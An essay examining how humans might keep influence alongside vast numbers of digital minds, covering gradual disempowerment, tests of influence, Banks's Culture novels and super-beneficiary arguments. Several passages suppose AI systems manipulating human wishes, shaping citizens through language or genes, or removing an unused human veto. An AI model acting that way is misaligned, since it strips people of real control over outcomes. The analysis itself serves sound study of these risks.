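# Human Influence in a Future Dominated by Digital Minds, and the Resources That Might Secure It

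## Why human influence would be in doubt even if humans survive

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may be an AI system or an emulation, which is a program that reproduces the workings of a human brain closely enough to think as that brain does. The term applies whether or not the mind is conscious. A biological human is a person whose mind runs on a living human brain, even if drugs, genes or implants have enhanced it.

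Even if humans survive the arrival of advanced AI, digital minds could come to do most of the thinking and work and hold most of the wealth. People in such a civilisation could be safe, healthy and far richer than anyone today, and still have almost no say in what it does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this relative disempowerment, in which humans keep considerable wealth in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because incomes and public services may improve the whole time.

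The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. If digital minds direct the expansion into space, humans who lose influence on Earth also lose influence over nearly everything that comes later.

### Four differences between digital minds and humans

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how much digital minds could differ from humans. Four of these differences bear directly on influence: copying, speed, cost of living, and motives that a designer can choose.

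Software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, and manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as the value of its output covers its cost. If one million digital minds doubled in number every year, after 13 years there would be about 8.2 billion (1,000,000 × 2¹³), roughly the number of people alive today. Another 13 doublings would bring the total to some 67 trillion, unless chips, energy or demand ran out first. A copy can also start work without having to grow up, so an owner can delete an outdated mind and immediately replace it with the newest version.

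Hardware is the practical limit on all this, but a loose one. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI already had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, they also observed that the stock of AI chips can double in a year, unlike the human population.

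*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses demand for each kind of use and the supply of AI chips to estimate that there will be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems, conscious or not, that show enough of five observable traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. This count is weak evidence about power, because in the median case most of the minds are companions, personal assistants and game characters, and game characters raise the total without deciding anything. Replacements for office workers matter far more to human influence, but they come to dominate the count mainly in Shiller's less likely, high-number scenarios.

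Speed compounds the effect of numbers. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year. If a human committee spent a week on a proposal, the mind would have about 19 years to prepare its reply, and a four-year term of office would feel to it like 4,000 years. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that at first twice the speed takes close to twice the hardware. On that estimate, the same machines could run one mind at 1,000 times human speed or about 1,000 minds at human speed, and their owner could pick whichever was more useful.

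Humans need food, housing, transport and medicine, while a digital mind needs chips and electricity. In a September 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They did not measure the cost of running a digital mind, but that would presumably fall too. Shulman and Bostrom offer a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A month of human life would then use as much energy as 120 months of digital life. If owners keep adding digital minds until the last one earns only its running cost, pay for everyone who competes with them will fall towards that cost, which may be far too little for a human to live on.

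Motives may be the difference that is hardest for designers of institutions to handle. Evolution gave humans their drives, but a designer could give a digital mind almost any wish, including one that requires no resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. A designer could also create what they call a super-beneficiary, a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can and so might have a strong moral claim to them. This freedom matters for human influence because someone could decide what a million workers, soldiers or voters want before they exist. They might choose minds that care about human wishes, but a company or government could equally choose minds that care about its own. A wish to make more copies of oneself, once present, would spread without further design because each copy would share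 it and make more copies.

### Influence has rested on being needed

People visibly steer large institutions through votes, consumer choice and strikes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have more influence through a less visible means, which is that economies and states cannot run without them and so have to keep them reasonably content. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Firms serve consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. States also need people to keep the economy going, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers and police, who could refuse an order. Even a totalitarian regime has to staff its security service with people.

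Political scientists have tested parts of this historical claim. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) examined 1,371 country-years between 1817 and about 2000 in which some men still lacked the vote, including 47 extensions of the male franchise. Without conscription, the estimated chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5%, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 11.9% in wartime. Wartime conscription had no effect on extensions to women alone, whom states almost never conscripted, which fits the idea that states gave the vote in return for service. States seem to have extended the vote when they were asking men to risk their lives, and hardly at all in return for the legal duty to serve.

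The evidence about taxpayers is more mixed. In theory, a government that must raise taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, while one that lives on oil money can buy loyalty or pay for repression. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) tested this with a new dataset on government revenue in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*. They found that greater reliance on taxes was associated with more democracy in every statistical model they ran, and the association was statistically significant in most. The evidence that non-tax revenue works against democracy was stronger than the evidence that taxation itself promotes it, which was patchy. Ross (2004) had similarly found in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, which covered 113 countries, that one version of the argument appeared valid and another did not.

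The American colonists are the best-known example of people using taxes to bargain for representation. Boucoyannis (2013), in *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation*, argues that they won it by overthrowing the government, not by making their taxes conditional on it. Her objection weakens the bargaining account but offers little reassurance, because a revolt also depends on people being able to threaten the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make such threats far less effective.

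Full automation, in which machines can do all work and human labour no longer limits production, would remove the leverage of workers and soldiers and most of the leverage of taxpayers at the same time. Humans who owned shares in the machines would still pay tax and could bargain as owners. But an experiment described in *Accountability and taxation* suggests that they would demand less accountability over public money than people taxed on their earnings. Participants demanded more when the money both came from citizens' own work and had been in their possession before the state took it. Dividends from automated firms would meet only the second condition, and payments straight from the state would meet neither.

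Rights can outlast the need that produced them. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that democracies without conscription were more likely to collapse or suffer a coup, and many people who cannot work or fight keep the vote. But all of those states still needed most of their citizens for something. Oil states come closest to not needing most of their citizens, and even they rely on human officials and troops.

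### How near this is

AI systems have not reached full automation as of late 2026. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI said in October that AI could not yet automate AI research. But Epoch AI reports that one in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people, and it judges that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

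Forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work have changed too much to be reliable. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The forecast date for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, moved from 2164 to 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A 48-year shift between surveys mainly shows how little anyone knows about the timing, and both surveys predate the systems of 2026.

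The most detailed forecasts about digital minds come from Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 who claimed no particular expertise. Their definition required a digital mind to be capable of subjective experience and to have a capacity for welfare (for being benefited or harmed) at least roughly as great as a typical human's, so a computer system that could think would not necessarily qualify. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin acknowledge in *Digital Minds* that, on some theories of consciousness, nothing digital could meet this definition.

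The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that the first one will exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. AI specialists gave a much higher median for 2040 than professional forecasters did (50% versus 15%), though there were only seven forecasters.

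Caviola and Saad then told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and asked how long the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would take to match that of various numbers of humans.

| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
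| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The table counts digital minds by their capacity for welfare, so one mind with a very large capacity could count as many humans. The means are much higher because a minority expected growth to take centuries. Assuming that a digital mind exists by 2040 also makes fast growth more likely. As one respondent remarked, if someone has built one by then, building one is presumably not very hard, and more will follow.

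Under the same assumption, respondents estimated the chance that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 such minds would consistently make each of three claims unprompted. The median estimates were 88% for claiming to have positive or negative experiences, 80% for claiming a right to legal protection from harm, and 70% for claiming civil rights such as self-ownership or the vote. Ten thousand would be a small share of a population that might reach billions. Respondents expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited over that decade, so a long dispute over whether digital minds should vote seems more likely than a quick decision to let them.

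Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. But a larger survey, of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, produced similar estimates. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that survey's median estimates as a 25–30% chance of subjective experience in AI by 2034.

Humans could lose their leverage well before any of these dates, because an AI system can do a job without being conscious. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought it unlikely that conscious digital minds would arrive before AI that matches people at almost all economically valuable tasks.

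### What a settlement has to decide

A settlement is the full set of rules that determines what humans and digital minds each own, decide and may become. Its drafters need a test of influence to tell whether humans would decide anything under it. They also need to justify giving humans a reserved share when other minds might get more good out of the same resources. A reserved share is a fraction of resources set aside for humans regardless of what they contribute to production. The drafters then have to decide how large the share should be, which could be a fraction of Earth's wealth or of the cosmic endowment, and what form of property would keep its relative value while everything around it grows.

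Property also needs protection, both from confiscation and from a gradual loss of control over the institutions that manage it. Voting rules must work even when voters can copy themselves. Drafters must decide what uplift to promise and who should receive it. Uplift means raising a person's mental capacities far beyond the present human range by biological or digital means. Finally, drafters must decide on timing. Humans can bargain hardest while the economy still depends on them, but that is also when they know least about the minds they are bargaining over.

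## Deciding what counts as meaningful influence

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its users any experience they wanted. Someone could enjoy a whole lifetime inside it without affecting anything outside. A settlement could similarly leave humanity happy but without influence, so its drafters need to measure influence separately from welfare.

Anyone measuring human influence also needs to say whose influence they are measuring. If one human commanded all the digital minds, that person would have enormous influence and the rest of humanity almost none. If five billion humans held a binding vote on how to use a thousand nearby stars, humans as a group would have great power, though each voter would have very little. A settlement can give the group real power and each member an equal part in it, but it cannot give billions of people large personal power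 over matters they share, because they would keep overruling each other.

### Four tests

The basic test of meaningful influence is whether important outcomes would differ if human wishes differed. Humans could get what they want without passing this test. A passenger who wants to go to Leeds and has boarded the Leeds train will get there, but the train would have gone without her. Disagreements are more informative, so a settlement could require a public record of every important matter on which most humans wanted one thing and most digital minds another, along with what happened. If humans never got their way in these cases, they would have no real influence. A record with no disagreements would also be worrying, because digital minds might be shaping what humans wanted. The wishes that count are those people would form without that influence, and these will be hard to identify if digital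 minds also write the news and teach children.

Range is the variety of important outcomes that human wishes affect. An assembly that votes daily on parkland decides less of importance than one that votes once a century on war. Range can shrink even if humans keep every power they have. Suppose a settlement lists the matters that humans decide, and nobody adds the design of new minds or the use of newly reached stars. Humans will then decide a falling share of what matters.

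Humans have entitlement if they hold their power by right rather than through others' goodwill. Republican political philosophers give the example of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Similarly, a ruler who asked her subjects every morning what they wanted, and then did it, would meet the criteria of dependence and perhaps range. She would not meet the criterion of entitlement unless something other than her own kindness made her continue.

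Human influence meets the growth criterion if it can increase as humans learn, enhance themselves and take on new ambitions. A five-year-old decides very little, but her parents' authority over her will end, whereas a dog will always be under its owner's authority. Vladimir Nesov uses the term "permanent disempowerment" for a future in which humanity survives but never gets more than a tiny part of the cosmic endowment. Such a future fails the growth criterion, however pleasant it is.

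### The case for an ornamental role

In an ornamental role, humans live in comfort and honour but change no important outcome. The best-known picture of something close to this is the Culture, a fictional civilisation in a series of novels that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks began publishing in 1987. Its people come from several humanoid species, none of them from Earth, but critics generally argue about them as if they were human. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its starships and most of its Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds that can each house tens of billions of people.

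In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes a society of thirty trillion in which no human or machine is exploited. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, and the work left for people is closer to a hobby. Banks accepted that people hate to feel useless. His remedy was Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations and tries to improve them. Its good works let everyone else feel useful vicariously.

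His account also gives citizens more political power than critics usually mention. Anyone can propose a referendum on any issue, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, a rival civilisation, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority that voted against war declared itself neutral. A supervising machine usually carries out what voters decide, and humans take turns as liaison officers. Banks described the levers of power as "extremely widely distributed, and very short". Starships do not need their human passengers at all, but even the most arrogant ship Minds at least pretend to listen to them.

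In a 2010 email interview with Roberts (2014), Banks said the Culture's people make art because they enjoy it, although they know almost any Mind could do it better. One reader recalls a scene in the novel *Look to Windward* in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, and that this takes nothing away from his achievement. The scene compares composing to climbing a mountain when a helicopter could fly to the top.

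Other readers defend the Minds for their competence. One says that if his life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess, he would let a chess program choose the moves, and that a Culture in which humans made the final decisions could not have won its war. This is a good argument for letting the program choose the moves, but not for letting it decide whether to play or what to stake. Humans could let digital minds run a war and still decide whether to start one.

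Some readers hope that Minds would keep needing humans because of comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything. Another reader answered with an example. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. If supporting the human takes no resources, the Mind gains slightly from the trade. But if the same resources could support a second Mind, two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while one Mind and one human could make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade therefore offers humans little protection once someone else can use the matter and energy that keep them alive.

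Another defence of the ornamental role is that most people already have little influence. If a typical worker left her job, someone much like her would replace her. Her purchases do not move prices, she has no say over which technologies arrive, and software she does not understand picks much of what she watches. Most people find enough meaning in family, friends and work anyway, so it might matter little to them whether the bankers, officials and engineers above them were humans or AIs. Defenders of this view grant that the change would be very bad for humanity as a single agent, but they doubt that the median human would feel much loss. They point to the descendants of aristocrats, who have lost their families' power but have medicine and comforts their ancestors never had.

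American election data support the claim that one person can do little. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state polls from the week before the 2008 presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the probability that it would be necessary for victory in the Electoral College by the probability that its vote would be tied in that case. They estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In the four states where a vote was most likely to matter (New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado), the chance was about 1 in 10 million. At the average odds, someone who voted every four years for 4,000 years would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of deciding an election.

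A tiny chance of deciding something large can still be valuable. If electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of a country's 300 million residents, the total at stake is $30 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $500 to the country, and a 1 in 10 million chance is worth $3,000.

This value does not vanish as the electorate grows. The philosopher Toby Ord proved a lower bound on the chance of casting a decisive vote, which Andrew Gelman discussed in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Ord considers a simple election without an electoral college and assumes only that the probability distribution of vote shares has a single peak. If that peak is on the favourite's side, no single result in which the underdog wins can be more likely than a tie. With n voters, there are about n/2 such results.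 If the underdog wins with probability q, a tie therefore has a probability of at least about 2q/n. For an underdog with a 10% chance in an election with 100 million voters, that is 1 in 500 million. Doubling the number of voters halves this minimum but also doubles the number of people the result affects, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

The cancellation works only if the electorate decides something important. Voters in an electorate with no real power could have the same chance of breaking a tie, but nothing would be at stake. The argument from ordinary life compares one powerless person today with one powerless person later, so it leaves out the loss to the group. People do care about that loss. Millions campaigned for India's independence, even though an ordinary farmer's chance of personally changing national policy stayed close to zero when it came in 1947.

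Outcomes can depend on what people want even when no one is in control. No generation has passed on its values intact, and even powerful politicians can do little about technological or cultural change. Yet religions, fashions and birth rates result from the choices of millions of people, and would have gone differently if those people had wanted something else. If AI systems made most of the choices, human wishes would no longer have that effect, so defenders of the ornamental role can't answer the concern by replying that humans as a group have never been in control either.

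The evidence about comfort is also weaker than it looks. Aristocrats' descendants can vote, and their governments still answer to people like them. The poor in rich countries won pensions and clinics in the same period that they won the vote. Neither case shows how a rich society would treat people who had no power over it.

### The case against

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, objects to the Culture, starting with its citizens' daily lives. When they ask a Mind how to get something, the Mind provides it, though it could have told them to work it out for themselves. Their very complicated games have no lasting consequences. They do not seem to get any cleverer with age, and they die after about four hundred years.

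Yudkowsky then compares the Minds with Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children supposedly defeat the White Witch, but Aslan does the real work and could have led the armies without them. He thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, and that the Minds spoil the Culture in the same way.

Yudkowsky thinks something would be wrong even if good laws stopped big Minds from meddling in people's lives and using them as pawns. He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom with no Minds around to take over as the main characters. He says that anyone who objects that such wealth would be impossible without the Minds has admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil.

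Yudkowsky would allow minds greater than human ones. He would like existing people to grow into Minds, at whatever pace makes for a good life, and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. New people could start out as Minds or have temperaments that keep them from feeling overshadowed. He opposes one person or group making that decision for the six billion people alive when he was writing. Because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of conscious mind, he concludes that designers should, if they can, make the first superintelligence one they know is not conscious.

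He also rejects Banks's remedy of good works. He argues that they cannot justify human lives if Minds could do the same work better and faster, and that eventually there would be nobody left to rescue. The remaining options are to keep superintelligences off the playing field of people with human emotions, or to give human-level minds a different emotional makeup.

The thought experiment shows that people who share Yudkowsky's preference lose something by living beside the Minds. It cannot show that the loss is too great, because he holds constant everything the Minds provide. One commenter complained that he was only stating his intuitions, which most people probably do not share. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what other kind of argument to give on a question of ultimate values.

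Much of the essay concerns the need to feel needed, which is a matter of welfare, and people could satisfy that need without having any influence. Another commenter proposed simulated adventures in which everyone gets to be a hero among newly created companions who care little about status. The companions' admiration would be genuine, and each adventure could be tailored to the person in it, but nothing outside the simulation would depend on what the heroes did. In Yudkowsky's argument, only the claim that existing people should decide what the galaxy becomes bears on a settlement, and that claim holds whether or not they feel useless.

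One commenter objected to Yudkowsky's alternative because, among six billion people, someone would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested that a single governing system could separate people who grew too fast from everyone else, or slow down their subjective time so that everyone's abilities rose at a coordinated rate. But that system would then decide how quickly any human could gain power, so humans would need some entitlement against it too, or they would be subject to one Mind instead of many.

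Critics of the Culture have gone further and questioned whether its people's wishes are their own. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, argues that all power lies with the Minds, who invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices that the hero's personality changes after he has spoken a foreign language for a long time. Banks told Roberts that Marain encouraged its speakers to think rationally and even humanely, and conceded that this made it less than culturally neutral. If a language can influence its speakers in this way, a free vote held in it is weaker evidence of what they would otherwise have wanted.

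The blogger Boris the Brave makes the most thorough case of this kind in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025). He finds the citizens suspiciously alike for such a huge population. The Culture seems to have no sociopaths and has to recruit an outsider when it needs one. Its technology would let a citizen raise and indoctrinate an army of clones, yet nobody has overrun the Culture that way, so he infers that something blocks such attempts, openly or covertly. He suspects that the Minds altered people's genes and perhaps also used very subtle propaganda.

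He also doubts that intelligence makes the Minds kind, because the novels contain other superintelligences with different values. The Culture's Minds destroy the few among them that drift far enough to go rogue. He concludes that superior force preserves the values the founding Minds happened to have, and that the humans are closer to pets than to independent agents.

Boris the Brave deliberately reads the books against their author's intentions and treats every gap in the plot as a fact about the Culture, but a novelist may leave out clone armies simply because they do not interest him. Some readers also like what Boris describes. One regards sociopathy as a disability that a decent society would remove, and thinks that any society needs some fixed values to prevent a murderous cult from destroying it. Both points are reasonable, but they leave open who should set those values. Humans who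 had chosen these limits themselves, and could revise them, would be in a very different position from humans whom the Minds had designed to want them.

The novels offer a clearer example of power that depends on goodwill. One Mind breaks the others' rules by reading people's thoughts without permission. The other Minds give it an insulting nickname but, as one reader points out, do not stop it. The Culture has no laws, only manners, which the Minds must enforce against each other, so a human whose thoughts the Mind had read would have no court to turn to.

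Humans could have a role somewhere between ruling the Minds and being their pets. Another reader suggested a superintelligence that commits to staying out of human affairs except to stop other superintelligences. He thought this extreme would have its own drawbacks, and that designers could look for a better point between it and full management. Under a superintelligence that stayed out in this way, humans would have wide influence over their own affairs and very little over anything else.

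### Why the Culture's humans do not enhance themselves

Readers on both sides ask why people who could apparently become Minds remain human. The answer bears on growth, because a limit that humans choose is very different from one that somebody imposes on them.

Banks treats human enhancement partly as a matter of fashion. The Culture has had long periods of extensive genetic alteration and of close connection between people and machines, but by the time of the stories it has returned, probably temporarily, to something more traditional. Its people are born significantly but not immensely more intelligent than their basic genetic inheritance would make them, and some have their personalities transcribed into AIs when they die. On this account, people could enhance themselves further, but most do not want to.

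One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that departures explain the pattern. In the later novels, an advanced civilisation can Sublime, which means leaving the material universe for another form of existence. If the people who most want to transcend humanity keep leaving, those who remain will be content with human life, but their contentment will be weak evidence of what the population originally wanted. Yudkowsky dismisses Subliming as a late addition that makes the earlier books nonsensical. The selection effect could still arise in a real settlement if enhanced humans left, or if the rules no longer classified them as human.

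Another commenter thinks that becoming a Mind would not be worth the trouble, because the Minds have little more to do than the humans. A drafter cannot tell from low demand alone which explanation is right. It would help more to know how many people apply for enhancement, how many are refused, whether those who go ahead are satisfied, and whether they keep their political rights. If hardly anyone applied in a society where digital minds taught every child, outsiders would have good reason to check whether the lessons discouraged people from applying.

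### Purpose when nothing needs human effort

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would live for if superintelligence arrived safely and humanity used it well. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose and technology can reshape human nature. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with earlier writers' "shallow" utopias, in which scarcity and sickness remain but society handles them better.

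Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, nobody needs humans to do jobs, but people still have reasons to do things for themselves. Under deep redundancy, those reasons disappear too. For example, people exercise today to stay fit, but tiny machines in the body could keep them fit instead. One reader worries that people in such a world could not help or teach each other, since a machine would always do it better. Bostrom thinks the loss of jobs is a relatively superficial problem compared with deep redundancy. He surveys possible sources of purpose at length without settling on one answer.

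Deep redundancy would make human labour pointless, but someone would still have to choose which goals to pursue. Machines may be able to create a city, a forest or a billion new minds on the same planet, and somebody has to choose between them. Humans could keep that choice after they had stopped contributing to the work, so they could have influence without being needed. Being needed does not guarantee influence either, since a conscript may be badly needed and decide nothing.

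Technology that can reshape human nature threatens this kind of influence more than idleness does. If digital minds could make people want whatever was easiest to provide, outcomes would match human wishes perfectly without depending on them. Control over changes to human motives is therefore one of the most important matters for humans to decide.

### The tests applied to three cases

A voter in a US presidential election, the British monarch and a citizen of the Culture all have some official role in government. The tests distinguish what they can change from what they appear to decide.

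| Test | US voter | British monarch | Culture citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | One voter has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result; the voters together decide it | Very little: no monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708 | One citizen has very little; the power of all citizens together is unclear |
| Range | Wide, including tax, law and war, but with only indirect effects on technology and culture | Every act of Parliament on paper, very little in practice | Any issue on paper, including war; Minds handle daily administration |
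| Entitlement | A legal right that courts can enforce, in a state that still needs its citizens | A legal position that Parliament can change | Custom and the Minds' goodwill, with no laws |
| Growth | Voters can organise, stand for office and change what government does | Real power has shrunk over three centuries | Some people become AIs, but most stay near the human level |

The monarch has the widest formal powers but is the least able to use them. A monarch who refused assent to a popular bill would probably lose the veto soon afterwards, so the veto survives because nobody uses it. A human veto over the decisions of digital minds could end up the same way. If humans went a century without using it, their first refusal would look like a constitutional crisis, and digital minds might have both the motive and the means to remove the veto. Humans could guard against this by occasionally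 vetoing decisions minor enough that the digital minds would accept defeat.

The American voter has the least personal influence if the monarch's private access to ministers counts as influence, but American voters together can remove a government. Full automation would weaken them as a group even if their legal right to vote stayed the same, so a score based on today's conditions would overrate the voter's influence in a settlement meant to last.

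The Culture citizen is the hardest to score. Humans and machines have equal votes, and the voters decided on war, which suggests that humans have considerable power. But the machine that runs an Orbital also operates its communications, library and public information, and carries out what the voters decide. Banks's essay describes no referendum in which humans and Minds disagreed, so it doesn't show who would prevail. The faction that refused to join the war is also ambiguous evidence. It left with millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, but Minds run the ships and most of the Orbitals, and the humans aboard could hardly have taken them away if those Minds had wanted to fight.

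## Deciding whether humans may claim a reserved share

Influence takes resources, and digital minds might do far more good with the same resources than humans could. Anyone who proposes a reserved share for humans has to explain why it would not be a waste.

Robert Nozick raised a version of this problem in 1974. He imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, and objected that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to them. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be like this. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" because "monster" is insulting. They also use the term "super-patient" for a being with higher moral status than a human, meaning that it matters more for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether super-patients are possible, so Shulman and Bostrom rest most of their case on super-beneficiaries.

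### Why digital minds might gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways to become a super-beneficiary. Three of them (copying, low living costs and speed) require no particular theory of what makes a life go well. The others mostly depend on whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge.

If pleasure is what matters, human brains are probably a poor way to produce it. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, but no single meal adds nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Boredom also soon dulls most pleasures. A designer of digital minds could remove the boredom and make pleasure as intense as the worst torment.

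If well-being consists of satisfied preferences, digital minds could have more of it than people by wanting things that take almost no resources to provide. They could also have unusually strong preferences, but there is no agreed scale for comparing the strength of preferences between minds. If well-being consists of a list of goods, digital minds might sustain more and deeper friendships than people can, pursue more elaborate projects without losing motivation, and never do anything wrong.

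Human-sized minds would be the most efficient at turning resources into well-being only by coincidence. If well-being rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it rises faster, a few giant minds would be best.

David Mathers criticised several of these steps in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. He pointed out that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, and that one built to excel at friendship or achievement might lack the balance that some philosophers think a good life needs. He also doubted that one mind's most intense pleasure could exceed another's. A commenter replied that someone could copy a human brain and alter the copy step by step to intensify its experiences, which would at least make the comparison easier to understand.

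Mathers's most important correction is that a large digital population could have more total well-being than humanity even if each member were no better than a human at turning resources into well-being. Numbers alone would support a claim to an equal share per head, but not to a larger one. He also notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans. This is a real gap, because nobody knows what hardware a conscious digital mind would need. But Shulman and Bostrom need only one of the routes to work, and Mathers does not show that all of them fail.

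In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, one human uses as much energy as 120 digital minds, so a utilitarian who valued a month of each life equally would give the energy to the digital minds. When wealth is shared between people, each extra dollar does less good for someone who already has plenty, so transfers should stop at some point. Digital minds might never reach that point, because once the existing ones had plenty, someone could create more. Even the resources used to feed the last human would do more good supporting digital minds, unless a month of human life was worth 120 times as much as a month of digital life or that human was useful to others. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarians would have to transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful, though they do not endorse this conclusion.

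### Equal treatment and the basic income

People who reject utilitarianism still face a milder version of the problem. Many of them favour a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, and Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if digital minds had an equal right to it.

Suppose governments could pay eight billion humans $20,000 a year each, or $160 trillion in total, and then extended equal payments to a digital population that starts at one million and doubles every year. The same total would give everyone about $9,900 after 13 years and about $2.40 after 26, which might keep a digital mind running but would not feed a human. Tax revenue would probably grow as well. But if owners kept adding minds until the last one earned only its running cost, that mind would add a claim but no surplus to tax. Giving equal weight to equal benefits would be even worse for humans, because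 the money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year.

Mathers replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people consider this unfair. Governments could similarly pay humans more than digital minds because humans need more to survive.

Need is a good basis for the claim while there is enough money for everyone. If there isn't, need alone cannot decide who goes without, because digital minds facing deletion also need money to survive. In the energy example, a government would have to choose between one human and 120 digital minds. Disability benefits are affordable partly because nobody can create a million new claimants overnight. Humans could therefore rely on need only if the settlement also limited the creation of new digital minds or made their creators pay for them.

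### Five defences of a human share

Existing owners could appeal to their property rights. Many people think that giving your possessions to whoever would benefit most is generous but optional, and that taking someone else's is wrong. If they are right, humans could keep whatever they owned when the first digital minds arrived, which would be nearly everything anyone owned. But property rights don't help people who own nothing, and nobody yet owns the stars that make up almost all of the cosmic endowment. *Super-beneficiaries*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that people who think in terms of rights and duties may not care much how distant galaxies are used. If so, they would readily accept a deal that gave most galaxies to digital minds, but they would also have little reason to reserve any for humans.

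Owners might also have stronger duties to help than this defence assumes. Mathers mentions a paper arguing that contractualists, who base morality on principles people could agree to, must give as much to others as utilitarians must. He had not read it, but guessed that its argument would not require humans to give everything to super-beneficiaries, who would be unlikely to face death or serious suffering without the money. That may be too optimistic, because Shulman and Bostrom think owners might routinely delete outdated minds that could have lived for a very long time, many of them mentally mature but only recently created. Those minds would have a strong claim to help.

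Humans could instead say that they owe more to their own community than to outsiders. Governments already spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and this defence would cover people who own nothing. It fails if digital minds join the community. Someone who has worked with a digital assistant for twenty years may have closer ties to it than to a stranger on another continent. People may also owe more to a mind they created than to a stranger, because they chose to make it and decided what it would be like. And if humans may favour their own kind, digital minds may too. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans, and say that anyone who makes this one should ask how it differs from racial supremacy.

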